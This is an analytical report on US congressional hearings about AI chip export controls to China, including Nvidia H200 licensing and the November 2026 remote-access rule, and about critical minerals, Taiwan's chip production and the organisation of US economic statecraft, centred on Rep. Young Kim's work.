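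Mast objected at a full committee hearing that month, saying the Chinese Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold it chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that his committee voted 42–2 the following week to advance his bill requiring licences for certain AI chips, despite opposition from inside the White House.

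The argument for selling is much the same as Sherman's in 2024, that if Nvidia cannot supply China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will get the customers and the money to improve. Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but returned within two weeks, still defends sales. According to the summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said under oath on 1 December 2026 that it would be good for America to sell China even Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, and admitted after repeated questions that there was evidence of chip smuggling. The summary is by the two chairmen, who both want tighter controls and chose the excerpts.

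Mast had published the licensing records on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD.

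These records are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. According to EconoTimes, the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips reached China. BIS also approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. Still, if military-civil fusion works as Kang described it, selling to Tencent and Alibaba is a risk whether or not they are on a list. The approvals also bear out Scissors's 2023 warning that even the Entity List is only a licensing process, so the government can name a company as a danger and later approve sales to it.

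### Kim's questions to Jeffrey Kessler

Kim questioned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 14 July 2026 at a full committee hearing on the bureau's budget. Kessler was asking Congress to double that budget, partly to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China. According to Rep. Young Kim's office (2026), she raised concerns that Chinese companies could obtain American-designed AI chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries (a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs). She also asked about the status of efforts to align controls on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands. Her office's account does not include Kessler's answers.

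The law already covered much of what worried her about the first problem. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. BIS had to repeat this on 31 May 2026, six weeks before the hearing, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. It had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce a separate Biden rule on AI exports, but the older requirement still stood. The remaining question was whether sellers and foundries could tell who was really behind an order.

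The committee was already trying to settle the second issue through legislation. In April it had advanced the MATCH Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced. The Dutch government opposes the bill.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. BIS restricted this in November 2026 with an interim final rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 H200s, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres that were already renting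 out that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also covers foundries, a subject close to Kim's first question. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now narrowed the ways it can do so, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. That should make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a subsidiary abroad, if the foundry can find out who owns the subsidiary.

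Some of the countries Kim had hoped to work with, especially Singapore, now face restrictions themselves. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

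The same rule formally cancelled most of the Biden rule that BIS had stopped enforcing. The cancelled parts included controls on some AI models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

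## Disputes over dependence on China and how to reduce it

Kim's hearings also covered US and allied dependence on China and on places that China threatens. Members of both parties mostly agreed that this dependence was too great. There was more disagreement about how much power it gives Beijing and how to reduce it.

### How well economic coercion works

At the May 2023 hearing, Matthew Reynolds presented a study of eight prominent cases of Chinese economic coercion over about 13 years. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, he said the most surprising finding was how ineffective the coercion had been. Beijing had mixed results in the short term and often suffered strategic setbacks later. China restricted Australian wine, coal and farm products, for example, but Australia kept calling for an investigation into the origins of COVID-19, and in 2021 it joined AUKUS.

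China's sanctions worked best against Mongolia and the Philippines. Mongolia was in recession and risked losing a cheap Chinese loan, so it apologised for inviting the Dalai Lama and promised not to do it again. The Philippine case is less clear, because a newly elected president, Rodrigo Duterte, changed the country's alignment. Reynolds thought these two countries had the weakest economies and political systems of the eight. He wanted the United States to help vulnerable countries in advance, through trade agreements that open the American market. He also wanted it to send relief quickly when China acts, because he said sanctions do the most harm before markets adjust.

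David Feith called the study valuable and accepted that China's record in such cases was very mixed, but he said those cases left out most of its leverage. In his view, other governments tolerated abuses in Xinjiang largely to avoid angering Beijing, and American film studios and companies watched what they said about China for similar reasons. He warned that China wanted to become a "super OPEC", controlling supplies that the world economy needs, as the oil exporters' cartel has tried to do with oil.

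Eight cases can show what happens after China openly punishes a country, but not how often governments give in beforehand, because then there is no punishment to study. Reynolds himself said that the threat of coercion can deter allies from challenging China. Feith's broader measure includes those governments, but it does not easily distinguish fear from indifference. Andy Kim pointed out that Washington had also struggled to respond to genocide in Darfur 20 years earlier, and that markets were not the only reason.

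Events in 2025 further supported Feith's argument. China restricted exports of seven rare earths that April, during the tariff fight with Trump. The Washington Times (2025) reported that shipments resumed after talks in London, and that in return China got relief on some technology export controls and student visas. This case fits Reynolds's finding that Beijing prefers to target goods where the structure of trade favours it, but his explanation of the Mongolian case does not apply, because the United States is neither small nor weak.

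Feith wanted the United States and its allies to trade less with China in strategic goods, after a formal investigation of who depended on whom. He agreed with Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican, that American spending on green energy was increasing China's leverage, and compared the situation to Germany's reliance on Russian energy before the war in Ukraine. Brad Sherman preferred a tariff on all Chinese goods, starting at 0.25 per cent and rising by 0.25 percentage points every month. He said this would put companies that stayed in China at a 40 per cent disadvantage by the end of the decade, though on that schedule the tariff would reach only about 20 per cent by then.

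### Taiwan's chips

In January 2024 Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told the officials testifying that one company in Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make memory chips, and asked how they were preparing for a Chinese attack. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, Thea Rozman Kendler of BIS talked about export controls, then conceded that this did not answer the question and offered to consult other Commerce officials. Connolly said he could not believe that this was the department's answer.

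Connolly named the wrong kind of chip. The 90 per cent figure usually refers to the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and the company is TSMC. According to a widely cited industry estimate, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the manufacturing capacity for these chips in 2019 and South Korea had the rest. Memory chips, which store data, come mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The mistake does not weaken his argument much, since TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's AI chips.

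He also assumed that an invasion would give China control of the factories. They would be hard to run without foreign machines, parts and engineers, so production would more likely stop, which would hurt China too.

C.S. Eliot Kang answered Connolly more directly, saying that the CHIPS Act was meant to spread production out and that a Taiwanese company was already investing in factories in the United States and Japan. Nathan Fick said Washington was trying to strengthen deterrence to allow time for those alternatives to develop, partly by sharing lessons from Ukraine with Taiwan. Connolly doubted that advice on deterrence would protect Taiwan's factories. But new ones take years to build. TSMC began making advanced chips in volume in Arizona only at the end of 2024, and it has kept its newest processes in Taiwan.

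With older chips, the worry is dependence on China itself. Feith had warned in 2023 against letting China dominate production of chips for cars and infrastructure. Kendler told the January hearing that her department was about to survey industry about its supply of older chips.

### The critical minerals hearing of July 2025

Kim devoted a hearing to critical minerals on 15 July 2025. In her opening statement (Young Kim's office, 2025), she said that China controlled 92 per cent of the world's rare earth processing, and that demand for lithium had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. She argued that American mines could not meet the demand in time because they were expensive to run, permits often took decades, and the federal government could not afford to subsidise expansion on the scale needed. She wanted to build supply chains outside China with allies, and saw opportunities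 in Trump's minerals agreement with Ukraine and an American-brokered peace deal in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Kim's 92 per cent refers to processing, which is a bigger problem than mining. Two months earlier, Elaine Dezenski of FDD had told the subcommittee that China controls the processing of critical minerals, though not necessarily all the minerals themselves, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript. She said unstable prices made it very hard for Western companies to enter the business. Ami Bera said that rare earths are not especially rare but that processing them is dirty, and he was not sure Americans would do it. He suggested building plants with allies in countries such as Malaysia or Vietnam.

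The July witnesses broadly agreed with Kim about the danger. Frank Fannon, a consultant and former State Department official, said that of the 50 minerals classed as critical, the United States imported its entire supply of nearly a quarter and more than half its supply of 29, according to Fox Business' *China's 'chokehold' over critical minerals has created 'life or death matter'*. These figures cover imports from all countries, not just China.

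Joe Manchin, a former senator from West Virginia, said the United States relied on China for over 90 per cent of its graphite, gallium and rare earths, and over 70 per cent of its high-grade cobalt and nickel. He wanted faster permits and less regulation at home, and he wanted to use deposits in Canada and Australia and refining in South Korea and Japan. He argued that the United States could hardly expect other countries to mine and process these minerals if it was unwilling to do so itself. The Washington Times noted that Manchin had recently joined the board of Ramaco Resources, which has a rare earth project in Wyoming and could gain from faster permits.

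Jose Fernandez, Biden's former under secretary of state for economic growth, said a mine can take up to 20 years to become fully operational, so he also wanted near-term measures. Manchin favoured tariffs as "guardrails" to stop China from undercutting American producers. Fernandez agreed about minerals that the United States has in the ground, but said tariffs do no good for the ones it lacks. They could even do harm, since an American refinery that has to import its ore would pay more for it.

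Press accounts of the hearing describe more agreement than argument between the parties. The Democrats differed with the administration mainly over the State Department's role. Northey (2025) reported in *Bipartisan bill secures State Department mineral focus* that Bera announced a bill with Kim and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam, on the day of the hearing. The bill would put the department in charge of American participation in the Minerals Security Partnership, a group of countries the Biden administration had brought together to counter China. It set aside $75 million for this and included safeguards on human rights and the environment. Trump was meanwhile cutting hundreds of State Department jobs and putting tariffs on allies. Bera had warned in May against dismantling the expertise needed to negotiate minerals deals.

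### The DOMINANCE Act

Kim and Bera introduced a larger bill, the DOMINANCE Act, on 13 January 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy group linked to FDD, the bill would create a Bureau of Energy Security and Diplomacy at the State Department and authorise Energy Security Pacts. It would also write into law the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, the Trump administration's successor to the Minerals Security Partnership.

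The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 45–0 in May (Bloomberg Law, *Critical Mineral Diplomacy Bill Advances in House Committee*, 2026). The full House passed it by voice vote on 8 June (Washington Examiner, *House passes bill to ease China's chokehold on critical minerals supply*, 2026), and it went to the Senate. Kim said that week that China's export restrictions and Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz had exposed U.S. vulnerability (Golden, *Leading bipartisan lawmakers on how to achieve US energy 'dominance'*, 2026).

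The pacts would coordinate the diplomatic, financing and technical help that different American agencies can give an ally's mineral supply chain, according to Young Kim's office (2026). If an ally wanted a refinery, for example, the State Department could negotiate with its government, the US International Development Finance Corporation could invest, and another agency could provide technical help. Kim pointed out in July 2026 that the previous year's defence bill had tripled the corporation's investment cap and given it a $5 billion fund for buying stakes in projects.

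Even with better coordination, a refinery that five agencies helped to build could go bankrupt if Chinese producers sold below its costs. In her July 2025 hearing statement, Kim accused China of manipulating prices. One remedy is a guaranteed minimum price, which the Pentagon promised the American rare earth producer MP Materials a few days before that hearing. The DOMINANCE Act does not explicitly impose price floors, subsidies or trade barriers. C3 News Magazine approved of this, warning that such policies could make Americans pay more for minerals through higher prices or taxes. That may be true, but private investors have less reason to compete with China without such policies.

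Domestic mining companies also supported the bill. In a joint statement with the head of the National Mining Association, Kim called for prioritizing domestic production but accepted that foreign partners would still be needed (Young Kim's office, 2026). A year earlier, she had emphasized the limits of American mining more.

### Reorganising economic statecraft

The pacts would require agencies to work together, and Kim had argued at a May 2025 hearing that the government was badly organised for this. The hearing was on economic statecraft, which means using economic tools for foreign policy aims and diplomacy for economic ones. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, Kim said the State Department had led this work for more than 170 years, until President Kennedy moved trade and investment functions to new agencies in 1961. She said this left American companies with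 less help abroad and exposed the American market to predatory foreign competition.

Congress provided for a special trade representative in 1962, partly because many members thought the State Department was too ready to give up American commercial interests for diplomatic reasons. The department kept its commercial attachés until 1980, when they moved to the Commerce Department's new Foreign Commercial Service. Kennedy therefore had little to do with one of Kim's main complaints, that these officers are few and spend most of their time on trade shows and other events.

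Both of the Republicans' witnesses wanted stronger coordination. William Norris of Texas A&M University said that the relevant powers were spread across more than 1,400 offices in 13 departments and 10 agencies. He proposed that the government decide what result it wants before choosing its tools, because each office now tends to consider only the tools it controls. Dezenski said the United States may have "launched an economic war without an economic pentagon". She wanted a deputy secretary of state for economic security, who could lead a command centre for all the agencies and prepare responses before a crisis.

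Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Matthew Goodman of the Council on Foreign Relations thought policy mattered more. Cutler said Asian officials found the United States unreliable and were making trade arrangements without it. She thought they could be working with Washington on China's practices but were busy negotiating over American tariffs. Goodman said the United States had no economic strategy for Asia, and he feared that cuts to the State Department would fall disproportionately on its economic work. He had also seen White House staff coordinate the existing agencies fairly well under Bush and Obama, which suggests the government can manage without a new structure.

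Andy Barr disagreed, saying tariffs had deepened negotiations with allies and China. But Cutler's objection is serious for Kim's minerals plan because the plan needs Japan, South Korea and Australia as partners. Even a well-run command centre would have trouble getting a country to share the cost of a refinery while another part of the US government was raising tariffs on that country's exports.

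Cutler agreed with Kim that the Foreign Commercial Service should return to the State Department, but she opposed moving trade policy there because it would suggest that geopolitics mattered more than American workers and businesses. Sherman wanted trade policy at State but had a similar fear about concessions. He asked whether the witnesses knew any accountants among the department's career staff, and none raised a hand.

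Norris and Dezenski differed over how much trade with China to give up. Dezenski proposed a "Near-Global Economy" that would shut out countries that do not accept market principles. Norris said only a small part of American and Chinese economic integration directly affects national security, and that the government should concentrate on that part. He suggested stockpiling essential goods that China subsidises while they are cheap. Bera liked the idea of a national stockpile. The Trump administration announced one for critical minerals in February 2026, financed mostly by a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank.

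Kim also asked Norris whether Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members scientific advice from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Norris said he was not a technical specialist but found technical advice useful in making policy, and Kim moved on. The question deserved more discussion, because members must judge claims about chip performance and mineral processing in five minutes, often from witnesses with a stake in the answer. Such an office could have caught Connolly's confusion of memory and logic chips.

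### Commercial diplomacy and shipbuilding in 2026

Kim again discussed how the government is organised in two hearings on commercial diplomacy. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in April 2026 she contrasted the scattered American system with China's highly coordinated, state-backed support for its companies. She said incremental changes would not be enough and again raised the idea of moving the Foreign Commercial Service into the State Department.

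By July she was promoting a more modest change, her Boost American Business Act, which would train State Department staff to help American companies where the service has no officers. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), she says the service has only about 200 people and covers roughly a third of American posts. The bill would leave those officers at Commerce. It would be easier to pass than a merger but would do little about the divided responsibilities she had criticised in April.

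Kim was also promoting a bill, the FLEETS Now Act, that would let the development finance corporation invest more in foreign ports that matter to supply chains. On 22 July her subcommittee held its hearing on shipbuilding. China now builds more than half of the world's commercial tonnage. Two and a half years earlier, Sherman had used shipping as an example of Chinese progress that need not worry Americans. He said it was fine if China had a big ship and Americans needed somebody to carry their cargo.
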